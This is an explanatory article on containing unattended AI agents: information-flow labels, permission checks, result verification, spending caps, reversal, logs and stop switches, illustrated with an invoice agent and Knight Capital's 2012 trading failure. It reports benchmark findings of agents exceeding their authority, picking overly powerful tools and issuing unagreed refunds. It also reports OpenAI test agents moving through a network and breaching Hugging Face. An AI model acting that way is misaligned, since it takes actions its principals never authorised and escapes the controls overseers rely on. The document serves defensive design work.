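Kravchenko and colleagues treat such data as "unknown". In their system, APPA, the agent can read and process unknown data freely until it attempts something that depends on the missing label, such as sending the data outside. At that point an approved program has to determine the label, within limits set in advance. If no program can, APPA blocks the action. This lets a company introduce labels gradually, starting with the data that its riskiest actions use.

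The invoice agent could therefore start work before anyone had labelled the whole archive. If it tried to attach an old contract to a reply, APPA would first have to determine who may read that contract.

Someone also has to describe the tools. FIDES wraps each tool in small programs that label its results, and GitHub uses a "guard" that, for instance, treats a comment from a collaborator as approved. If GitHub's system starts to cover Slack or a company database, each will need its own guard, but the part that compares labels will stay the same.

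A single tool call can also both read and send data. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company. Before the call, the agent has read nothing secret, so a check of the agent's current label would let the call through. APPA therefore adds the label of the data the tool is going to read before deciding whether to allow the call. It also checks the result afterwards, because a tool may return data not listed in its description, but that check comes too late to stop any email the tool has sent.

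### Labels that spread until nothing can move

Labels can become stricter as data is combined, but they never relax by themselves, a problem researchers call label creep. Suppose one invoice agent keeps everything it reads in memory. By the time it reaches its second invoice, it has read an untrusted email and a secret bank record, so everything it writes is labeled secret and untrusted. It then can't send a reply or change a record for the other 198 invoices that day.

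In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much a better arrangement of agents can help. Without using language models, they ran invented tasks of up to 20 tool calls through groups of agents connected in different ways, and counted the share of calls that either introduced a secret label or ran under one. The agents kept every label they encountered, and nobody could remove one.

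Labels spread further when agents had to pass messages through others. When four of 20 calls were sensitive, routing every message through one central agent raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points compared with direct links. Using more agents reduced the spread because each one was exposed to less of the data, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Restricting the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped.

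No arrangement completely stopped secret labels from spreading. Even with exactly the direct links the task needed, some calls ran under a secret label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to remove labels from data.

Event-triggered work has an advantage here if each email starts a fresh run with no memory of earlier ones. The labels then start fresh too, so one supplier's data can't restrict how the agent handles another's. A company loses this advantage if it gives the agent a memory shared across runs so that it can learn from past invoices.

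APPA applies a similar idea within a run. The agent can start a temporary copy of itself to read a suspicious document. The copy takes on the document's label and returns only an answer in a fixed form, such as one of five categories, while the original agent keeps its own label. A malicious document can still make the copy pick the wrong category, so the company has to decide whether the original agent may rely on the answer.

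On two sets of test tasks, agents using APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of their work, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The result holds only for the policies the researchers tested. The paper's corresponding author works at the software company Archestra.

### Who may release the data

Someone needs the authority to lift a restriction. Endorsement raises the trust label, so that data from outside may influence an important action. For example, an accounts employee who phones a supplier to confirm new bank details is endorsing them. Declassification lowers the secrecy label so that protected data may be released.

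A person can endorse a piece of data once instead of approving every action that follows from it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an email listing ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again, but if the agent reads it without an endorsement, the user has to approve each action separately.

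Prudentia builds on FIDES, and several of the same Microsoft researchers worked on both. It gives the planning model the labels and rules in advance so that the model can look for a permitted way to complete the task. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 human decisions across the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks.

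These figures are encouraging for unattended work because they measure what an agent can finish when nobody answers. They also depend on the assumption that anyone who does answer decides correctly. A mistake matters more in an endorsement than in a single approval, because if the user misses an instruction hidden in the email, that instruction can affect all the agent's later actions.

Kolluri and colleagues left declassification, the permanent removal of a label from data, out of Prudentia. They argue that whether private information may be shared depends heavily on the situation, so a person should approve each transfer. For example, approval to send a supplier's bank details to the company's bank should not also allow them to appear in a newsletter.

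APPA is built on the same principle. An authority can permit one exact tool call that the data's labels would otherwise block, and the data keeps its labels afterwards. The authority may be a person, a fixed rule or a second model, and the company sets limits on what each may permit. Fixed rules are the most useful at night because nobody has to be awake to apply them. For example, the company could let ordinary code reduce an account number to its last four digits and allow those digits in a reply to the address on the supplier's record. The supplier could then check which account the company will pay.

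## What do action rules and data rules still miss together?

Suppose the company's action rules and data rules both work as intended. In March, supplier 212 delivered £9,000 of goods and the company paid for them. In May, the supplier's new bookkeeper couldn't find the payment and billed for the same goods again, as two £4,500 invoices with new invoice numbers. Each invoice arrived in its own email, which started a separate run.

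In both runs, the invoice agent prepares a £4,500 payment to the account on file. The action rules allow it because the amount is below the £5,000 cap, the account is correct and a genuine delivery record exists. The data rules allow it because the account number comes from a trusted record and an outside email may supply an amount of up to £5,000. The company pays £9,000 it doesn't owe. Nobody authorised that, and a single £9,000 invoice would at least have gone to the finance manager. Applying the cap to each whole invoice wouldn't help, because there are two invoices.

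An agent can also decide on its own to make a payment below the cap. In a test from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an operator asked a support agent for an immediate $1,200 refund, although the agent's role allowed at most $500 per call. The agent should have passed the request to someone more senior. No refund exceeded $500 in 60 trials, but in nine of them the agent issued a partial refund that the customer hadn't agreed to. To prevent this, the system would need another rule, such as one requiring the customer's recorded acceptance or a manager's authorisation.

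### Choosing between permitted routes

Security engineers try to give a program only the access its task needs, a principle known as least privilege. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent's needs depend on the plan it picks. To check that goods arrived, the invoice agent could look up one delivery record, or it could send the whole purchase ledger to another company's analysis service. A system that grants exactly what the chosen plan requires would let the agent send the ledger if it picked the second plan.

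One proposal is to compare plans before granting any new permissions. The agent should first look for a plan that achieves the goal to the required quality using only the permissions it already has, and ask for more access only if it finds none. Some plans can still be hard to rank, such as one that reads sensitive files on the company's own machines and another that sends less sensitive data to an outsider.

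Models don't reliably choose a less powerful tool when it is enough for the task. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) presents ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that provides three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones for each task. Human reviewers checked that the ordinary tools were enough. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that models often chose a more powerful tool anyway, or switched to one, especially after a temporary failure. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) found that its base model chose overly powerful tools at a rate of 45.2%. A prompt about privilege lowered this only to 41.2%, or to 37.9% after extra training.

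A company can forbid the ledger export if someone anticipates it. If the company has permitted both routes for good reasons, the model chooses between them. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting access in stages, so that the agent first explores with limited access and then picks a plan that fits its existing permissions. They leave open how much access exploring should require.

### Limits lost between systems

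A restriction can also be lost when one system passes it to another, as with the email that only Alice was meant to receive. The company's policy might allow payments only to supplier 212 at the account on file, but if the bank offers only a general permission to create payments, it would accept a payment to anyone.

Zhou and Zhang state the condition that the whole arrangement has to meet. Let P be the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and checks that implement it, and E(M(P)) all the effects those controls allow. A mapping α describes these effects in the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The limits survive if

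α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

The controls may allow less than the policy does, which prevents some useful work, but they must never allow more. This condition covers everything the controls make possible, even if the agent never does it. A month of correct payments to supplier 212 would therefore not show that the bank would refuse an incorrect one.

Software can check the condition only if someone has written the policy and the tools' effects in a simple enough formal language, the description of those effects leaves none out, and the agent has no unmonitored way to act. As a step towards this, Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which would list the resources each tool operation may use, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make. The check would miss any effect that a contract omits. Contracts could also go out of date, for example if a vendor's supplier look-up tool kept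 the same name and inputs but started forwarding queries to another company. Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing each version's code and network traffic with the previous version's, but their survey doesn't test the idea.

### Small permissions that add up

In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents and lets each buy one. Both obey their limits, and the user gets two items. A retry can also buy a second item if the first request timed out after the purchase had gone through.

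Engineers have dealt with such problems in ordinary software for decades. An agent reserves part of a shared allowance before buying, and the system checks the allowance and makes the reservation in one indivisible step so that two agents can't both take the last item. The agent also keeps the same identifier when it retries a request, so the shop can recognise a repeat. But after a timeout, a model may form a new plan, split the request or switch tools, which gives the repeat a different identifier. The supplier's bookkeeper caused the same problem by giving an old debt two new invoice numbers.

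Even with a shared allowance, a request with an unknown outcome is hard to handle. If the system releases the reserved amount, the company may pay twice, but holding it indefinitely may block a legitimate payment. The right choice depends on whether the outside service can cancel requests, detect duplicates or report what happened. Zhou and Zhang list recovery across services with different abilities as an open problem.

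### Violations that no single run contains

A monitor that checks each run separately misses some violations, as with the replies that might reveal other suppliers' prices. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that may tell others when its user is free but must not let the reasons for busy periods affect what it offers. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the user has a confidential interview at the same time and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is acceptable by itself, but the user's free times are the same in both runs, so the difference suggests that the private reason influenced the reply.

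Pandey and colleagues prove that no monitor, however capable, can detect any of these violations if it checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. Each run complies on its own, so flagging either would be a false alarm. A model's behavior also varies by chance, so with a real agent even comparing many runs gives only statistical evidence.

They then asked nine language models to judge the assistant's steps in ten scenarios, each repeated three times. Eight models never blocked a step. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked at least one step in 3 of the 30 trials, but also in 1 of 30 harmless trials. When the researchers showed the same models both runs together, eight found the problem every time and Llama-4-Maverick found it in 17 trials.

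A violation that builds up within one run is easier to catch. In 22 of 60 runs of a calendar task, an agent running Qwen3-30B disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to. Checking each action against the stated purpose still left 20 violations. A guard that tracked total disclosure prevented all of them and blocked no harmless runs.

Some violations show up only when runs are compared. To deal with these, a company can accept false alarms, compare runs as they happen, or audit them later. It can also withhold the private information from the model that writes the reply. If the invoice agent's replies shouldn't depend on what other suppliers charge, the model that writes them doesn't need those prices.

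### When the result differs from the approved action

An approved action can have effects the approver didn't expect. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database makes the change and reports success, but a routine stored in the database also adds a notification that nobody approved. A rule on the tool call can't detect this because the call was correct.

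Their system, EffectMatch, compares results instead of requests:

1. Before the action, the application lists the exact changes it approves.
2. EffectMatch checks that it can observe or block every route by which the action could leave a lasting change. If it finds another route, it refuses to start.
3. The database carries out the action provisionally, so it can still undo everything.
4. EffectMatch records all the changes, including those made by stored routines, and compares them with the approved list.
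5. If the two match exactly, the database saves the changes. Otherwise it undoes them, and later steps that depend on the action don't run.

The researchers tested EffectMatch on 12 tasks from shopping, customer support and travel. They worked out the correct result of each task before running it, then introduced faults such as a missing change or an altered value. EffectMatch saved all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 incorrect ones. A conventional safeguard, which undoes changes when a tool reports an error, accepted all 117 incorrect runs because no tool reported an error.

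In a test on three database tasks, a rule written for AgentSpec, a monitor for tool calls, stopped all nine unapproved changes that were visible in the command. It stopped none of the 27 faults that appeared only in the result, while EffectMatch stopped all 27.

A larger test covered 206 tasks, but its approved results came from earlier correct runs, so it shows that the comparison works, not that a company could list the right results beforehand. In 108 runs with live agents, half of them with EffectMatch, every agent produced the correct result. Those runs show that EffectMatch can work with real agents, but not whether it would catch their mistakes.

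EffectMatch can't undo a payment that another company's system has made. It can restrict the request, check the outcome if the bank reports it, and stop later steps if the outcome is wrong or unknown. It would also have approved both payments to supplier 212, because each produced the application's expected result.

### How often agents overstep

Where no rule covers a case, the result depends on whether the agent recognises the limits of its instructions. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) test this with AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks developed from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as finishing it and which actions go beyond it. An agent exceeds its authority if it takes any of those actions, even if no harm follows. In one task, a user asks for help with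 a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post there from the user's account.

Each task also puts some pressure on the agent. The researchers define 14 kinds, including:

- a vague request;
- an old instruction that still seems to apply;
- an urgent item next to the one the agent should handle;
- a permitted route that takes longer than a forbidden shortcut;
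- a forged approval.

They tested four models, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

| Model | Crossed the line, low effort | Crossed the line, high effort | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 94.8% |

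The overall rate was 19.2%, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and framework. More reasoning helped GPT-5.6 Sol but made Claude Sonnet 5 worse, and had almost no effect overall. The paper doesn't give a rate for each kind of pressure, but it compares ordinary pressures with malicious ones in 87 matched pairs of tasks. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious instructions, so a company that worries only about attackers would overlook much of the problem.

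These rates don't apply to everyday work, because the researchers built the tasks from known failures and left the forbidden actions technically possible. The benchmark may miss some overstepping, because each run had a five-minute limit and only the listed actions counted. A model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on overstepping.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. This doesn't prove that asking helps, since the agents chose when to ask. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked and overstepped, it asked only after overstepping. The simulated user also always answered, but the finance manager won't answer a question at 02:14.

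Good judgement still helps. An agent that noticed the March goods on both new invoices could hold the payments, even if nobody had written a rule about re-sent bills. But when the researchers ran 30 tasks three times in every configuration, the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of cases, and the invoice agent runs 200 times a day.

Judgement can also change when a company or its vendor changes the model. In Pandey and colleagues' calendar test, Gemma-4 never disclosed too much, while Qwen3-30B did so in over a third of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no leak in 80 runs of a scheduling test, but nothing other than the model's own behaviour protected against one. A monitor that checked each run separately could not have caught a leak without also raising false alarms.

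### What checks on the whole sequence need to know

Several systems check an action against the steps that led to it. Ravindran and Deochake found this harder than checking single calls. Without its rules about combinations of calls, their system still judged single calls correctly but failed on harmful combinations. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes keeping a record of each session so that software can refuse forbidden combinations. According to Zhou and Zhang, its guarantee assumes that the restrictions are adequate and that the system decides on one action at a time.

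Hossain and colleagues turned the file-tracing software behind their approval display into an automatic gate, which suits unattended runs because nobody has to read anything. It compares the steps' combined effect with the user's original restriction. Across 120 attack runs on each of two small models, the gate reduced harmful effects from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7. With the gate on, each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The gate caught 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 64% when some events were missing from the record.

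*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks whether each step stays within the authority that earlier steps passed on. This authority starts with a grant, and later steps cannot expand it. If a user asks an agent to find free slots in a calendar, the agent may read the calendar, but the system blocks it from searching related emails, even though the agent's account can open them.

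Of 1,248 constructed workflows, 1,008 should have been blocked. The system blocked all of them, while the best simpler method missed 509. The correct answers came from the same definitions that the system enforces, so the perfect score mainly shows that the software follows its design. In a harder test, a language model wrote 300 plans without seeing the rules, and the system blocked 207 of the 223 forbidden steps it encountered. The researchers left out decisions that depended on ambiguous wording, which may be the hardest in practice.

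The prototype also blocks any step whose inputs come from two separate earlier steps, such as summarizing two reports that the user is allowed to read. It would probably stop the invoice agent from comparing an invoice with a delivery record, a check the company wants.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies limits like those of attenuated tokens when one agent calls another. Agents completed 86.9% of tasks, and the system intervened in 94.8% of events that broke a policy, which let about one violation in 20 through.

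The checks with the most detailed tests all need information that somebody has to prepare:

| Check | What it needs in advance | What the researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing where files came from | The user's restrictions and a full record of reads, copies and transfers | 24 attack scenarios and harmless counterparts, written for the test |
| Authority passed from step to step | A correct grant, descriptions of the tools, and control of every route to them | Constructed workflows, plans written by a model and a small trial with real file software |
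| EffectMatch's comparison of results | The exact approved changes and every place a change could persist | Mostly public benchmark tasks with faults added on purpose |
| Comparing separate runs | Which information may affect a reply and which differences matter | Ten versions of an invented scheduling task |

None of these tests measures how often the checks would prevent a mistake in a working business.

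The checks on steps and files work within one run, so they would also miss the resent invoices, which arrived in separate runs. The company needs a record that covers all runs, such as an unpaid balance for each purchase order. If its accounting software kept this balance, the March payment would have reduced it to zero, and the software could refuse both new invoices whatever their numbers. Some honest invoices would also exceed their orders, for instance because of a delivery charge, and would have to wait for the finance manager.

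## How can unattended actions be capped, recorded and stopped?

Checking the unpaid balance on each purchase order would stop the second payment to supplier 212, but only because somebody had foreseen that bills might be resent. Some mistakes will get past every rule a company writes. The company can still limit the damage by listing which actions may run, capping their size and number, delaying their effects, keeping a way to reverse them, logging them and being able to stop the agent. These controls help even when nobody has recognised that a particular action is wrong. The best-documented precedent is automated share trading, in which software placed orders without individual approval long before AI agents existed.

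### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, cost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

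The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had traded enough shares to complete a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (an on/off marker on an order) that had once activated it. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers and nobody checked the work, so the flag still started Power Peg on the eighth.

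When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without the counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second, in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them as they arrived, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

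Knight also had no procedure for halting the router. Its staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

Knight had broken a rule that already existed. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection. According to its text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker needs controls reasonably designed to do the following:

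- Reject orders that would exceed credit or capital limits set in advance, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole.
- Reject orders that exceed price or size limits, singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.
- Restrict trading systems to approved people and accounts, and send surveillance staff an immediate report of each trade.

The limits have to work before an order reaches the market, and they must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A narrow exception lets the broker assign some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but the assigning broker stays responsible. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually.

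Knight checked orders mostly before they reached the router, the component that turned 212 orders into millions. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate check at the last point before the market, such as comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be a program that compares the number of payments going out with the number of invoices that came in. It could flag 300 payments on a day with 200 invoices without reading the invoices.

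According to the SEC (2013), in its announcement of the penalty, Knight's reviews largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In a smaller incident in October 2011, one of Knight's desks mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether other systems could send bad orders.

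### How far the comparison goes

Like Knight's router, an invoice agent can repeat one mistake many times before anyone reads a warning. Both need a limit on the total as well as on each action, placed after the last component that can multiply actions. The demand for direct control also applies to invoice agents. If the only payment limit is a setting in the agent vendor's product, an update could change it, so the company should set the limit in its own accounting system or at its bank.

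Every order on an exchange has a price and a size, so a broker can add up a morning's orders in dollars and compare the total with its capital. But an AI agent might make a payment, send an email, delete a file and change someone's access rights in one run, and these actions have no common unit. A company can cap each kind separately, but a count is a poor measure of harm, since ten deleted files might be ten old drafts or a year's accounts. Knight Capital could also sell the shares it had bought by mistake, though at a loss, while a company can't take back an email its agent has sent.

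An AI agent may also work around a limit. If payments are capped, it might split an invoice into smaller ones, whereas Knight's router only repeated the same fault. The controls used in trading suit the agent's payments well, its record changes less well, and its replies to suppliers hardly at all.

### A list of everything that can start

A company can't cap or stop an agent it doesn't know about. Power Peg was still on a live server and could run nine years after Knight stopped using it. Knight's written description of its systems at first left out a trading group that produced a large share of the firm's orders, and until July 2012 it omitted the desk that had traded on test data. Staff had to find and fill such gaps before they could assess any of the controls.

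For AI, the inventory should include every feature that could start, even if it is switched off today, because an update may switch it on. For each one, the company needs to know:

- what triggers it and who owns it;
- which credentials and tools it uses;
- which model and instructions it runs on;
- what its limits are and how to stop it.

Starting with the most important systems is a better way to find automated processes than asking departments what they use, which will miss features nobody noticed. Anything that changes the accounting records, for example, needs a credential, so listing the credentials that can write to them will reveal most of the automated processes involved, including those nobody registered. The list will miss agents that use an employee's login. For workflows on GitHub, the company can search its own projects for the files that define them, much as Wang and colleagues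 did for public projects.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. For many of the business products, the documents didn't make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs. Twelve of the 30 agents had no documented usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. Some of the missing functions may exist, because the researchers didn't test the products for them and only four of the companies gave substantive corrections.

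### Working out the worst case

Suppose the company opens an office in Dublin with its own copy of the invoice agent. The accounting system lets this copy pay at most €5,000 at a time and make at most 20 payments an hour. Something goes wrong, every payment from then on is fraudulent, and the office discovers this and stops the agent after six hours. The loss can't exceed

€5,000 × 20 × 6 = €600,000.

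The calculation holds regardless of why the agent failed or how clever the fraud was, as long as the caps cover every route to the money. If two copies of the agent each have their own allowance, the bound doubles. The bound also depends on how the software counts an hour. If the count resets on the hour and the trouble begins at 9:59, the six hours to 15:59 touch seven clock hours, and the agent could make 140 payments worth €700,000. A rolling count, which covers the 60 minutes before each payment, avoids this.

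A loss of €600,000 is still large for a small office, and the easiest way to reduce it may be to limit the total paid. If the accounting system also blocked payments beyond a total of €50,000 in any 24 hours, the six-hour loss could not exceed €50,000. An overall limit matters even more when problems take longer to discover. Anthropic took 72 days to find Claude's false police tip, and in that time the two original caps would allow losses of up to €172.8 million.

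Tight caps also delay legitimate work. The main office handles 200 invoices in an eight-hour day, or 25 an hour, so a limit of 20 an hour would leave a queue every evening. A company can review a few months of ordinary payments and set the caps somewhat above the busiest hour and day. Requests above the cap should wait for a person to review them rather than being dropped, since they may be genuine requests on an unusually busy day.

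### Delay and reversal

A delay can reduce the loss further, but only if a person or an automatic check examines the actions before they take effect. If the Dublin office held every payment for eight hours and discovered the fraud after six, it could cancel all of them and lose nothing. Railway now delays deletions, and GitHub's Agentic Workflows hold an agent's changes until the agent has finished. InfoQ's *How GitHub Is Securing Agentic Workflows in Modern CI CD Systems* describes GitHub analysing the held changes before it applies them.

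*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that can be reversed exactly after they take effect from those that can only be compensated for, such as buying a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee. Some actions can be neither reversed nor compensated for. The paper traces this approach to Garcia-Molina and Salem's 1987 work on databases, which paired each step of a long transaction with a second step that would compensate for it if a later one failed. For a mistaken payment to an honest supplier, the compensating step might be a credit on the next invoice.

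Even undoing an action exactly can do damage if someone has since worked on the same data. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had a second writer change another paragraph, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all four test files. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the second writer had changed the same line, the merging program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

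They found a similar solution for databases, which is closer to what an accounts department needs. The program changed a value back only if the record still held what the agent had written. This worked when other records had changed, and it did nothing when someone had since corrected the same record. If the invoice agent had altered 30 suppliers' details overnight, this method would restore the details nobody had edited since and keep any corrections staff had made that morning. The tests were small and made the changes one after another, so they don't cover people editing at the same moment.

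Waghmare and Sufi's design treats an edit as irreversible and withholds it if the software can't confirm that it has saved the old state first. Their draft registry labels 115 of 536 tools, about a fifth, as irreversible in any case.

Research on agents has paid little attention to reversal. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works provide any way to roll back. It recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it. If a supplier's account number later turned out to be false, a company could list every payment that relied on it.

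### Why leaked data has no such limit

Suppose the Dublin agent may send 20 emails an hour, and one goes to a stranger with a spreadsheet of 3,000 suppliers' bank details attached. The rate cap doesn't help, because one email is enough to leak them all. The loss from a payment is limited to its amount, but the harm from a disclosure depends on what the data is and what its recipients do with it. They can copy it, sell it or use it a year later, so the harm can keep growing after the office finds the leak and shuts the agent down.

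Limiting attachments to ten records is worthwhile because it would prevent the spreadsheet from being sent. It would not cap the possible loss in euros, though, since a single line of text can contain a password.

Deleting a sent message doesn't help once someone has read it. Waghmare and Sufi classify intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible even if the sender can delete the stored copy, and their system doesn't let a company lower that rating as long as the action is still a disclosure. A backup restores the company's own data but doesn't affect anyone else's copy.

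Some leaks can be partially remedied. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents obtained credentials from Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. A company can make stolen credentials useless by replacing them, but it can't make downloaded code private again. Controls for information like that code have to work before it leaves, through limits on what the agent can read, labels on the data, a list of permitted recipients or a hold on outgoing messages.

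### What a log must contain

After a bad night, the finance manager needs to know what happened, what else the same fault affected and what to correct. In the earlier example of a fraudster who posed as supplier 212, a useful log of the run would contain:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An email that arrived at 02:13, with its identifier and authenticated sender |
| Principal | The invoice agent, acting under the finance manager's grant |
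| Inputs | The email, its attachment and the supplier's record as they stood at the time |
| Model | The exact version, with its instructions and tools |
| Proposed action | Pay £4,700 to the account named in the email |
| Rule decision | Blocked under version 12 of the policy, because the account didn't match the record |
| Effect | No payment made, according to the accounting system |

The last entry in an action's record should come from the system that would have made the change, because an agent may wrongly report that it has or hasn't made a payment.

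If the agent had borrowed the manager's login and the payment had gone through, a log of account activity would show only her name. An investigator might change her password, but that might not stop the agent if it held a token that was still valid. The log also wouldn't help anyone find the email or the other suppliers the fraudster had imitated. Similarly, staff at Knight couldn't quickly tell where new positions were coming from, because the account with the $2 million limit collected them from several sources.

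*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) gives a sample record for an email that a monitor held for approval. The record contains the policy version, the decision, the time, and fingerprints of the proposed action, the system's state and the previous record. A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data does. An altered record therefore no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. In a prototype on one computer, writing a record typically took less than a millisecond. Fatmi works for the company behind the system.

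An investigator can apply the same policy to the same action and state, and get the same decision. But the model may answer differently the second time, so the log has to include its original output. Fingerprints can confirm that a stored email is the original, but they can't recreate it, so the company must keep the inputs as well. The log then holds bank details and private messages, and the company has to protect it like any other confidential data.

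Financial regulators have started to discuss such records, separately from the logging duties in AI statutes. In its 2026 oversight report, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, describes logging generative AI prompts and outputs and tracking which model version a firm used and when, according to the law firm summary *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (Debevoise, 2025). FINRA also lists the difficulty of tracing multi-step tasks as a risk of AI agents.

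Products differ in how much they record. GitHub logs network traffic, exchanges with the model and tool use, according to InfoQ's *How GitHub Is Securing Agentic Workflows in Modern CI CD Systems*. Among the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, ten showed detailed traces of actions along with the model's reasoning, and six summarized the reasoning without detailed records of tool use. A company that chooses one of those six would need its own monitor between the agent and the tools to fill in most of the table above.

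### Who stops the agent, and how fast

Logs and alerts limit damage only if somebody acts on them. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in a test, according to Axios. On-call staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the test could continue. The agents broke into Hugging Face the following month. Unlike Knight's staff, OpenAI's had read the warning, but the test continued by default and they saw no reason to stop it.

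OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to its most serious alerts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, about an incident it has studied closely.

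OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. Knight's entire failure took 45 minutes, and in an hour the Dublin agent could pay out €100,000 under its first two caps. For actions this fast, software should stop the agent first and then call a person. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. In one of Knight's trading groups, some strategies already shut down automatically when they hit a loss limit, but the router had no such limit. A false alarm in the accounts department delays a few invoices, so the company can use a sensitive trigger.

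A stop switch also needs the right scope. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, says operators can use its Agent Kill Switch product to stop a single request, a session, one agent or everything in a customer's account. The company in the example could stop the Dublin agent and leave the main office's running. The switch cuts the agent's traffic to the model and to other agents, and Axios reports that it also blocks the agent's credentials. MuleSoft says the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it. But the product works through MuleSoft's own gateway, so it presumably can't stop an agent that reaches the bank by another route.

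Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied. They found none for four agents that run autonomously (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n), and events can trigger the last three with nobody present. Some business platforms only let users stop every agent at once or withdraw an agent from use. These findings date from the end of 2025, and a company should test a product's stop control itself before relying on it.

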